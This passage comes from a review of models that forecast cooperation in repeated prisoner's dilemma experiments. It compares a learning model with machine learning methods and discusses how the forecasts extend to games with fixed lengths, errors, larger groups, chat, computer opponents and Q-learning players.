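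The differences are larger for held-out groups. Boosted trees did about as well as the learning model on new sessions, but their error tripled on held-out groups. A tree predicts averages of the cases it was fitted to, so its predictions for games outside the range of the data roughly match what happened in the nearest games. A linear regression on g, l and δ as separate predictors also did worse on held-out groups (0.0344) than one on ΔRD alone. The two were nearly equal on new sessions, so the theory behind ΔRD seems to help mainly with extrapolation. Andrews and colleagues found a similar pattern for lotteries, where an economic theory transferred better than flexible methods did.

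The learning model's advantage over the best algorithm, support vector regression, is 0.0059 in this test. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0003 to 0.0122, so it just includes zero. The interval may be too narrow, because Fudenberg and Karreskog resampled predictions for single sessions, and sessions of the same treatment probably have similar errors. With only five groups, one or two could account for much of the difference.

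In the second halves of sessions, the learning model predicted significantly better than lasso, support vector regression and the linear regression. The article's introduction also lists boosted trees, but the interval for that comparison in its appendix includes zero (−0.0007 to 0.0076). Chance also limits how accurately any method can predict here, and the model's error was only slightly larger than the variance between sessions of the same treatment.

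The comparison somewhat favours the learning model because its designers knew these data when they chose its form. Fudenberg and Karreskog also acknowledge that the particular versions of the algorithms they used may explain part of the gap in the third test. 161 sessions are few for machine learning, so a much larger collection of experiments could change the ranking.

### Where the advantage comes from

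The three tests concern averages over whole sessions. Fudenberg and Karreskog also predicted cooperation in each round of each supergame in held-out sessions, and their online appendix reports the errors for first rounds and later rounds separately.

| Method | Round 1 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Learning model | 0.0261 | 0.0329 |
| Lasso | 0.0296 | 0.0334 |
| Boosted trees | 0.0310 | 0.0327 |

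The learning model is better only in round 1. The researchers kept its first-round predictions but replaced its predictions for later rounds with four fixed averages, one for each possible outcome of round 1. The error for average cooperation rose only from 0.0138 to 0.0139. Using boosted trees for the later rounds lowered it only to 0.0135.

More complicated versions of the model did not help much either. The errors below are for average cooperation in new sessions.

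| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| People learn whether tit-for-tat or Always Defect is better | 0.0191 |
| People learn which of three pure strategies pays most | 0.0175 |
| Recent supergames count more than older ones | 0.0143 |
| Responses in later rounds depend on ΔRD | 0.0140 |
| People also learn how to respond to each outcome | 0.0139 |
| Basic model with six parameters | 0.0138 |
| Basic model with two types of people | 0.0136 |

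The two versions with pure strategies are significantly worse than the basic model, and the other differences could be due to chance. Fudenberg and Karreskog suggest that people may learn mainly about round 1 because that learning raises their earnings most. In their simulations, a player using the best fixed rule earned 43.6 per session on average. Learning how to play round 1 raised this to 54.3, and also learning how to respond in later rounds added only 1.1.

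A second type of player adds surprisingly little, given that other studies find clear evidence of different types. One reason is that people who start out the same can come to behave differently, because those who meet several cooperative partners early on learn to cooperate and those who meet defectors learn to defect. To see how large this effect could be, Fudenberg and Karreskog simulated sessions in which everyone followed the same learning rule, then applied strategy-frequency estimation to the simulated choices. The table compares the results with estimates from real participants in the least and most favourable of Dal Bó and Fréchette's six treatments from 2011.

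| Treatment | Players | Always Defect | Suspicious tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32, δ = 0.5 | Real | 70% | 26% | 4% | 0% |
| R = 32, δ = 0.5 | Simulated | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.75 | Real | 12% | 3% | 33% | 36% |
| R = 48, δ = 0.75 | Simulated | 7% | 8% | 32% | 30% |

The method found several "types" among identical simulated players, in fairly realistic proportions. Estimated strategy shares can therefore overstate how much people differed before they started playing. People may still have differed a good deal, since in both treatments the real data contain more steady defectors than the simulations.

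### Predicting the next choice

The online appendix also compares how well the models predict a person's next action, using cross-validation folds that hold out people rather than games. Some of the models allow for several types of people and estimate each person's probable type from their earlier choices.

| Model | Types | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last action | – | 84.6% | 0.429 |
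| Memory-1 model with ΔRD | 1 | 83.8% | 0.360 |
| Memory-1 model with ΔRD | 3 | 87.6% | 0.294 |
| Learning model | 1 | 87.6% | 0.321 |
| Learning model | 3 | 88.3% | 0.288 |
| Pure strategies, fitted to each treatment | 11 | 88.2% | 0.311 |
| Boosted trees, one round of history | – | 90.8% | 0.225 |

The memory-1 model with ΔRD is the model in this comparison most similar to Nay and Vorobeychik's two-part logistic model. It has one logistic curve in ΔRD for round 1 and another for each of the four outcomes of the previous round. With one type, it was slightly less accurate than the rule that people repeat their last action, but it had a lower loss. The learning model with one type was almost four percentage points more accurate.

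Part of that gain may not come from learning. In these tests, e depends on the person's actual opening moves and payoffs. Someone who likes cooperating and usually does well from it will build up a high e, even if past payoffs don't influence their choices. So e also contains information about what kind of player they are, which could be why adding more types improves the learning model less than it improves the memory-1 model. Fudenberg and Karreskog interpret the same result as a sign that learning explains many of the differences between people, and the test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

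Boosted trees were clearly the best method for predicting a new person's next choice in a familiar game, but the worst of the fitted methods for predicting average cooperation in held-out groups. The second result is more relevant to forecasting behaviour in a new game.

### Why long sessions end up so differently

The median session in the data has 21 supergames. To see where behaviour might settle in the long run, Fudenberg and Karreskog simulated 1,000 sessions of 10,000 supergames each for each of the six 2011 treatments. The table gives median cooperation at the end, followed by the range containing the middle 90% of sessions.

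| R | δ | ΔRD | 14 players per session | 100 players per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | −0.32 | 1% (0–4%) | 1% (0–2%) |
| 40 | 0.50 | −0.11 | 1% (0–5%) | 1% (0–2%) |
| 32 | 0.75 | −0.07 | 6% (0–38%) | 5% (0–28%) |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 40% (0–79%) | 43% (15–64%) |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 51% (18–83%) | 52% (35–68%) |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 80% (54–100%) | 79% (68–88%) |

In the fourth treatment, sessions with the same rules and the same kind of players ended up with anywhere from no cooperation to 79%. Luck matters this much because the model reinforces any opening move that earns a positive total. Suppose 40% of players in that treatment open with cooperation, supergames last two rounds, and nobody returns to cooperation after a one-sided defection. Those who open with cooperation then earn about 0.46 on average and those who open with defection earn about 0.44, so both groups become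 more likely to repeat their opening move. After 100 supergames at this rate, their log-odds would have moved by about 8 in opposite directions, making their choices almost certain. The final cooperation rate therefore depends heavily on which habit each player happened to form early on.

In the least favourable treatment, by contrast, opening with cooperation loses money unless about half of the partners also cooperate. Most people learn to defect whatever happens at the start, so the range is narrow.

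Random matching and random choices average out in larger groups, but supergame lengths do not, because everyone in a session shares them. With 1,000 players, the range for the fourth treatment is still 24% to 60%. It narrows to 44% to 49% if every supergame also has exactly the expected length.

The forecasts for 10,000 supergames assume that the effect of experience never fades, so early luck can have permanent effects. If people gradually forget old supergames, a session might recover from an unlucky start. The data can hardly test this assumption, because 90% of the real sessions had between 6 and 65 supergames. A version of the model that gives recent supergames more weight predicted slightly worse, but only in these much shorter sessions.

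The simulated spread is realistic for sessions of ordinary length. Among treatments with ΔRD between 0 and 0.15, the middle 90% of real sessions had average cooperation between 15% and 70%, compared with 21% to 65% in the simulations. An experiment with two or three sessions per treatment can therefore easily give a misleading comparison between games in this range. A useful forecast for such a game would include the likely spread as well as the average.

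In simulations of the model with g + l fixed at 3, raising g and lowering l reduced cooperation when ΔRD was high and increased it when ΔRD was low. For games with a high ΔRD, the basin of attraction of Always Defect implies more cooperation instead, because a smaller l shrinks the basin. Fudenberg and Karreskog note that too few experiments share the same ΔRD but differ in g and l to check the model's prediction directly, but a new experiment could test it.

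### Neural networks and language models

No study published up to December 2026 appears to have fitted a neural network or language model to human choices and then tested it on held-out treatments of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Lin and colleagues fitted a network to Nay and Vorobeychik's data, but they tested it on randomly chosen sequences from games that were also in its training data.

*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) is an ambitious attempt at a general model of human choice. The model is Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, trained further on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychological experiments described in words. For people held out from these experiments, its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models. It also predicted choices in some experiments that were absent from its training data. One had a new cover story, and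 another had three options where similar training experiments had two. The additional tests included economic games.

Those tests resemble predicting a new treatment, but most of them score one choice at a time, given the person's real earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also let the model generate its own sequences of choices in three types of experiment, none of them a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and its behaviour was broadly similar to people's. They list economic games among the areas they still want to add to the training data.

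In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) studied 411 people who played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple computer opponents. They used a language model to write and improve short programs that predict people's moves, and compared these programs with a recurrent neural network and an extended version of experience-weighted attraction. The method could be useful for repeated games in general, because it searches for the form of a model as well as its coefficients. But the payoffs were the same throughout, so the results don't show whether the programs can predict behaviour under new payoffs.

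Other researchers ask language models to play without fitting them to human choices. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses a design like Dal Bó's, with δ of 0, 0.5 or 0.75 and fixed-length games that match the expected lengths. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares five small open models with people, and each model's cooperation rate differed from the human rate. These models are much weaker than the best ones in late 2026, so the result may not apply to newer models. It also doesn't measure how well any of them would predict people after training on human choices.

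### Comparing the learning model with the thirty-game model

Nobody seems to have tested the learning model and Nay and Vorobeychik's logistic model on the same held-out games. Fudenberg and Karreskog do not cite Nay and Vorobeychik's article. The published errors look similar, at about 13 percentage points for the learning model on held-out groups and for the full logistic model on held-out games. But they are not directly comparable, because one is for averages over whole games and the other for single sessions. The logistic model's games also include fixed lengths and random payoffs, which the learning model was not built for.

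The public copy of Nay and Vorobeychik's data does not identify players or supergames, so it is unsuitable for the learning model, but Fudenberg and Karreskog's 161 sessions contain the data needed to compare the two models fairly. In those sessions, the logistic model's variables for fixed lengths, random payoffs and reversed choices would drop out, leaving r1, r2, δ, their products, the last actions and the round number. A researcher could fit this reduced version to four of the five groups and simulate the fifth, as in the existing test. Adding the supergame number and its product with ΔRD to the first equation would show whether a regression that allows for experience can match the learning model, or whether simulating each player's experience improves the predictions.

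## Games that differ in more than payoffs and continuation probability

A new game may have a new value of a variable the model already includes, such as a continuation probability of δ = 0.95 when the highest in the fitting data is 0.75. It may also have a feature that none of the earlier games had, such as chat before play. A variable for such a feature would be zero in every row of the fitting data, so the regression cannot estimate its coefficient, and the model makes the same prediction with or without the feature.

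Predictions for new values can be quite accurate. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, had 240 people play games with the payoffs of Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment but with a continuation probability δ of 0.9 or 0.95. They tested R = 40 and R = 48 and took results for R = 32 from earlier experiments. The predictions below come from a straight line fitted to the log-odds of cooperation in the six 2011 treatments, with a constant of −0.61 and a weight of 5.9 on ΔRD.

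| R | δ | ΔRD | Predicted cooperation | Actual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 47% | 36% |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 55% | 52% |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 76% | 80% |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 81% | 83% |
| 48 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 92% | 89% |
| 48 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 94% | 88% |

The typical error is only six percentage points. Some of this accuracy may be luck, because the 2011 rates are for first rounds and the new ones are averages over all rounds. The task is also easier than it looks, because although both values of δ are new, only the two games with R = 48 have a ΔRD outside the range of the 2011 games. A new kind of game has no such overlap with the earlier data unless theory can express its new feature using variables already in the model.

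### A known last round

The thirty-game model has an indicator for random endings and a single coefficient for the round number, which is too little to describe how cooperation ends in games of fixed length. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel review the experiments on such games in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. In one of the first experiments, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had people play 25 supergames of ten rounds each. In 95.6% of the last five supergames, both players cooperated at first and both defected from the first defection onwards. Only 17.8% of the first five followed this pattern.

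By the end of Andreoni and Miller's sessions, cooperation in the ten-round games was above 60% in round 1, stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and was below 10% in round 10. A straight line in log-odds from 60% in round 1 to 10% in round 10 gives 26% in round 6, about half the actual rate. Adding the previous round's actions allows the predicted path to curve, because pairs that stop cooperating rarely start again. But a linear time term still makes a first defection only gradually more likely, while in these games it goes from rare to almost certain within a few rounds. The round number also doesn't indicate how many rounds are left, since round 4 is the last round in some of Dal Bó's games and an early one in Andreoni and Miller's.

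The number of rounds remaining would be a better predictor, ideally with separate indicators for the last few rounds. Even then, the coefficients would have to change with experience. Suppose everyone cooperates until a planned round or until their partner defects, and half the players plan to defect from round 8 and half from round 9. Cooperation is 100% in round 7, 50% in round 8 and zero in round 9. If every player then plans to defect one round earlier, cooperation in round 8 falls from 50% to zero, while cooperation in round 5 stays at 100%.

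Selten and Stoecker's participants planned to defect earlier in later supergames, with the average round they intended for their first defection falling from 9.2 in supergame 13 to 7.4 in supergame 25. Embrey and colleagues treat these figures with caution, because Selten and Stoecker inferred some of the intentions from written comments, and the participants included in the average changed from one supergame to the next.

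Andreoni and Miller seem to have found the opposite. In two of their treatments, the average round of the first defection rose during the session, from below 2 to above 5. Different payoffs could explain the contrast, but so could their averaging method, which included pairs that never cooperated. Suppose that early in a session 30% of pairs cooperate until a defection in round 9, while the rest defect in round 1. The average first defection is in round 3.4. If 80% of pairs later start by cooperating but have their first defection in round 7, the average rises to 5.8, even though cooperation ends sooner in the pairs that start with it. A model therefore needs to predict separately how many pairs start by cooperating and how long they continue.

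Extrapolating from how behaviour changes with experience is risky too. If the trend in Selten and Stoecker's data continued at the same rate, players would intend to defect from round 1 after about 43 more supergames. Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round supergames over 20 weekdays. The first defection moved to earlier rounds, but partial cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the participants never defected first, even when this cost them a good deal of money.

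### Choices that a computer sometimes reverses

When a game includes random errors, a partner's defection may be unintentional, so accounting for errors may take more than adding their rate to a regression. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber distinguish two responses. A lenient player does not punish a first defection, and a forgiving player returns to cooperation after punishing one. Tit-for-tat is forgiving but not lenient. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and the computer reverses one choice, they take turns defecting until another error occurs. After the same error, two Grim players never intentionally cooperate again, while two players who retaliate only after two defections in a row keep cooperating.

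A model fitted to games without errors would predict that cooperation breaks down too easily in games with errors. At the pooled rates from the 161 sessions, two players who have just cooperated both do so again 93% of the time. If the computer reverses one choice in eight and their intentions stay the same, this falls to 72%. After a defection, the model would give the defector's partner a 31% chance of cooperating. In the favourable games of Fudenberg and colleagues, players actually cooperated 66% of the time after a partner's first defection.

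The thirty-game model can predict a weaker reaction to every defection as errors become more common. But leniency applies only to the first defection, so a model needs some memory of earlier rounds to represent it.

### Partners who change within the game

Camera and Casari (2009) studied repeated play among strangers who change partners, so the coefficient on the partner's last action does not measure a response to the person a player is about to meet. A player who has just met a defector may also defect against the next partner, out of caution or to punish the group, but a model fitted to fixed pairs provides no evidence of how often this happens.

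Guilfoos and Pape (2016), in *Predicting human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma using case-based decision theory*, explained these data with a theory by Gilboa and Schmeidler in which people judge an action by how well it worked in similar situations:

value of an action = sum over past uses of it of [similarity to the present situation × (payoff − aspiration)]

The aspiration is the payoff a person hopes for. An action becomes more attractive when its payoff exceeds the aspiration and less attractive when it falls short. The similarity weights determine how much an encounter with one stranger matters when the person meets another.

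Guilfoos and Pape's model fitted the changes in cooperation over time better than the existing probit model. They estimated an aspiration level between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, so mutual defection disappoints people and makes them more willing to try something else. In Fudenberg and Karreskog's learning model, a supergame of mutual defection has no effect on the next opening move. This difference may help explain why Guilfoos and Pape forecast that cooperation would begin to rise if the games ran longer. They expected the largest increase in a treatment where people could see past actions but not who had chosen them. An experiment with longer games would test the model more strongly than its fit to the existing data does.

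### More than two players

Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, compared groups of two, three, four, six and nine. If a share c of the other players cooperate, a cooperator earns c − (1 − c)l and a defector earns c(1 + g). The parameters g and l therefore have the same meaning in every group, and the equilibrium threshold g/(1 + g) is the same too. Average cooperation fell from 57.2% in pairs to 13.2% in groups of nine, whereas a model that uses only the payoffs and δ would predict the same rate for all group sizes.

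Larger groups are riskier for a cooperator because a single defector is enough to end cooperation among Grim players. If each of the other N − 1 players independently picks Grim with probability p and Always Defect otherwise, Grim is at least as good as Always Defect when

δ ≥ A / (A + p^(N−1)), where A = pg + (1 − p)l

For two players and p = 1/2, this is the usual risk-dominance threshold. If p stays at 1/2, each additional player doubles the expected number of further rounds needed to make cooperation worth the risk. When g and l are both 1, the threshold for δ is 0.67 for two players, 0.80 for three, 0.89 for four, 0.97 for six and 0.996 for nine.

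A rough calculation suggests that this threshold could be used to extend a two-player model to larger groups. Going from two to nine players lowers ΔRD by 0.27 on average across the three payoff tables in the experiment. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, first-round cooperation changed by 10 to 17 percentage points for every 0.1 of ΔRD above the threshold, so it would be expected to fall by 28 to 46 points. It actually fell by 44 points in the experiment.

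The match may be partly a coincidence, because people in this experiment could change their action at any moment. A supergame lasted 60 seconds on average, and the software recorded choices every tenth of a second, so δ is 0.9983 if each recording counts as a round. If people need a full second to react, the relevant δ is closer to 0.983, and the nine-player game no longer passes its threshold. Researchers who want to add such games to a regression first have to decide how long a round is.

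The experiment also allows a new comparison between ΔRD and the basin of attraction of Always Defect. Two payoff tables, one with g = 1 and l = 2 and the other with g = 2 and l = 1, had the same ΔRD. The basin predicts less cooperation in the first, where the loss from being exploited is larger. Martínez-Martínez and Normann found slightly more cooperation there in every group size. The difference is only about three points in their regression and could be due to chance, but it does not support the basin's prediction.

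Group size affected learning as well. Between the first and last seven supergames, cooperation rose by 29 points in pairs and 45 points in groups of three, but did not rise in larger groups. A regression would therefore need an interaction term between group size and experience.

In a second set of sessions, people used a slider to choose any level of cooperation between 0 and 1. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's regression implies that, midway through a session, the slider lowered cooperation by about 25 points for pairs with g = l = 1. Because the outcome is now a level of cooperation, a logistic curve for the average cannot distinguish a group in which everyone chooses 0.5 from one in which half choose 1 and half choose 0, although people may respond to the two quite differently.

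### Talking before the first round

Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, adapts the same threshold to games in which people can chat before they play. If talking makes them more confident that the other player will cooperate, p should be above one half, and Andres suggests 0.9. The experiment, run in Potsdam with 132 students, used δ = 0.75, T = 100, R = 90 and P = 80. Some pairs could chat for 60 seconds before each supergame.

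| S | Chat | Assumed p | Threshold for δ | δ minus threshold | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | yes | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 0 | yes | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 78% |
| 70 | no | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 51% |
| 0 | no | 0.5 | 0.90 | −0.15 | 22% |

A model without a term for communication would predict the same cooperation with and without a chat, so it would miss a difference of 46 points when S is 70 and 56 points when S is 0. Setting p to 1 would also be wrong, because the threshold would then not depend on S, and people who had chatted still cooperated less when S, the payoff from being exploited, was lower.

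The new threshold puts the four treatments in the right order but does not explain the size of the differences. The two middle rows have almost the same margin, yet their cooperation rates are 27 points apart. The order also depends on setting p = 0.9. When Andres asked people in the second treatment how likely the other player was to cooperate in the first supergame, the average answer was 85%. With p = 0.85, the threshold rises to 0.71 and the margin falls to 0.04, below that of the third treatment.

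A simple indicator for communication might work just as well. Chat raised the log-odds of cooperating by 3.4 when S was 70 and by 2.5 when it was 0, but with only 30 to 42 people per treatment, these two effects could easily be the same. The indicator would leave out what people say, which a forecaster can't know in advance. Andres used a machine-learning method to sort the chats into two groups. In one, people mostly agreed to cooperate, while in the other, they also discussed defection, risk and trust. Cooperation in late supergames was significantly lower after chats of the second kind.

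### A computer whose strategy people know

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed uncertainty about the partner by telling 100 students that their opponent was a computer that played Grim. Each student played four supergames at each of six values of δ. The relevant threshold is then the equilibrium one. With g = 1, a player maximising earnings should cooperate whenever δ is above 0.5.

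First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7, an increase in log-odds of about 5.7 per unit of δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette's coefficient for the seventh supergame between people corresponds to an increase of about 2.4 per unit, and their estimates for the fifteenth supergame with g = l = 0.5 imply about 3.6. Starting from 9.5% at δ = 0.1, those two slopes would predict only 31% and 48% cooperation at δ = 0.7.

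Duffy and colleagues attribute the stronger response to the lack of uncertainty about the opponent. Their design may also have contributed, since every participant faced all six values of δ and would easily have noticed the differences. In most of the experiments used for the other estimates, each participant faced only one value.

People did not always follow the threshold, even against a known strategy. They opened with cooperation in 48% of supergames, although it was the better choice in only a third. In later rounds they cooperated too little. The chance of another round never changed within a supergame, so anyone who was right to cooperate in round 1 had no reason to stop. Yet 29 of the 100 participants switched from cooperation to defection for good in at least five of the 17 supergames that lasted more than one round. Many of them were probably trying to guess the last round and defect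 in it. If people do the same with human partners, some defections after mutual cooperation may have little to do with distrust.

About half the participants (52%) also made the opposite mistake at least once, by cooperating after they had defected, which cannot make a Grim player cooperate again. A model of this game would need to include the correct threshold and allow for mistakes and guesses about the ending.

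### Other games with two actions

The formulas for r1 and r2 produce numbers for any game with two players and two actions, even if it is not a prisoner's dilemma. One example is a stag hunt with T = 3, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. Because R is larger than T, cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator even if the game lasts only one round. The ratio r2 is 4/3 in this game, although it is below 1 in every prisoner's dilemma. A fitted logistic curve would still return a probability between 0 and 1, so the forecaster could not tell from the output that the game was not a prisoner's dilemma.

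The effect of the previous round may not carry over either. In a game where players earn most by taking turns, both players in a successful pair switch actions every round. In the pooled prisoner's dilemma data, having cooperated in the last round raises the log-odds of cooperating again by about 2. A model with that weight would predict that people repeat their actions just when they are most likely to switch.

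Models that derive choices from payoffs are more likely to work across such games. In belief learning, people use past play to estimate what others will do and favour whatever earns most against it, so the modeller can apply the same model to a new game by changing the payoff table. *A generalized approach to belief learning in repeated games* (Ioannou and Romero, 2014) extends belief learning to repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma.

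### Players that are not human

Kasberger and colleagues also ran their games with Q-learning algorithms. Q-learning stores an estimate of long-run earnings for each action after each possible outcome of the previous round. After every round, it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate for the next round)

The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main simulations. The algorithm usually takes the action with the higher estimate but sometimes picks one at random, less often as training continues. Two algorithms trained against each other until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or until they had played a billion rounds. The table compares their cooperation after training with the average for people over whole sessions.

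| δ | R = 32: people | R = 32: algorithms | R = 40: people | R = 40: algorithms | R = 48: people | R = 48: algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8% | 0% | 21% | 0% | 45% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 19% | 0% | 60% | 0.4% | 68% | 31% |
| 0.90 | 36% | 9% | 80% | 39% | 89% | 66% |
| 0.95 | 52% | 38% | 83% | 55% | 88% | 60% |

People cooperated more than algorithms in all 12 games, significantly so in eight. Both groups responded to R and δ, but adding an indicator for algorithms would not be enough to adapt a model of human play, because it would shift the log-odds of cooperation by the same amount in every game. The actual gap in log-odds between people and algorithms varies. With R = 40, it is 6.0 at δ = 0.75 and 1.3 at δ = 0.95.

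Algorithms can respond to the previous round in the opposite way to people. With R = 48 and δ of at least 0.9, the most common strategy among the algorithms was to cooperate only after both players had defected. Two algorithms using this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. A model fitted to people would predict 97% cooperation after mutual cooperation and 5% after mutual defection, and it would be wrong in almost every round. It could still get the average cooperation rate roughly right, because those two predictions average about 50% and the pair cooperates half the time.

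The algorithms' behaviour also depended on details of training that have no counterpart in a model of people. When Kasberger and colleagues trained them in groups of ten, with a new partner for each supergame, this strategy disappeared and Grim became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. In the original pairs, a large increase in random exploration cut cooperation from 39% to about 20% at R = 40 and δ = 0.9 but raised it from 55% to 85% at δ = 0.95, so a coefficient for exploration would have to change sign between these two games.

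### When a new variable is enough

Adding a variable to the model can work if a game's new feature changes how much people cooperate but not how they respond to the previous round. If the feature changes what the previous round means, the equation for later rounds needs a different form.

| Change | What a variable could capture | What needs a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Known last round | Rounds remaining, alone and combined with experience | The decision when to stop cooperating |
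| Reversed choices | The error rate and its effect on responses | Leniency that depends on earlier rounds |
| Changing partners | Average cooperation under one matching rule | Which past encounters influence a choice |
| More players | The higher risk-dominance threshold | Responses to partial cooperation in the group |
| Chat before play | Whether people can talk | The effect of what they say |
| Known computer strategy | A threshold without uncertainty | Mistakes and guesses about the last round |
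| Other two-action games | Very little | How people choose between actions, given the payoffs |
| Learning algorithms | Very little | The learning rule and the training |

Even when a variable can capture the change, estimating its coefficient requires running games with the new feature. A pilot session could provide a first estimate, which the forecaster could then apply to games with other payoffs. The estimate would be rough, because sessions of the same treatment typically differ from their average by 12 to 14 percentage points. One session would be enough to detect an effect as large as that of the chat in Potsdam, but measuring a change of five or ten points would take several.
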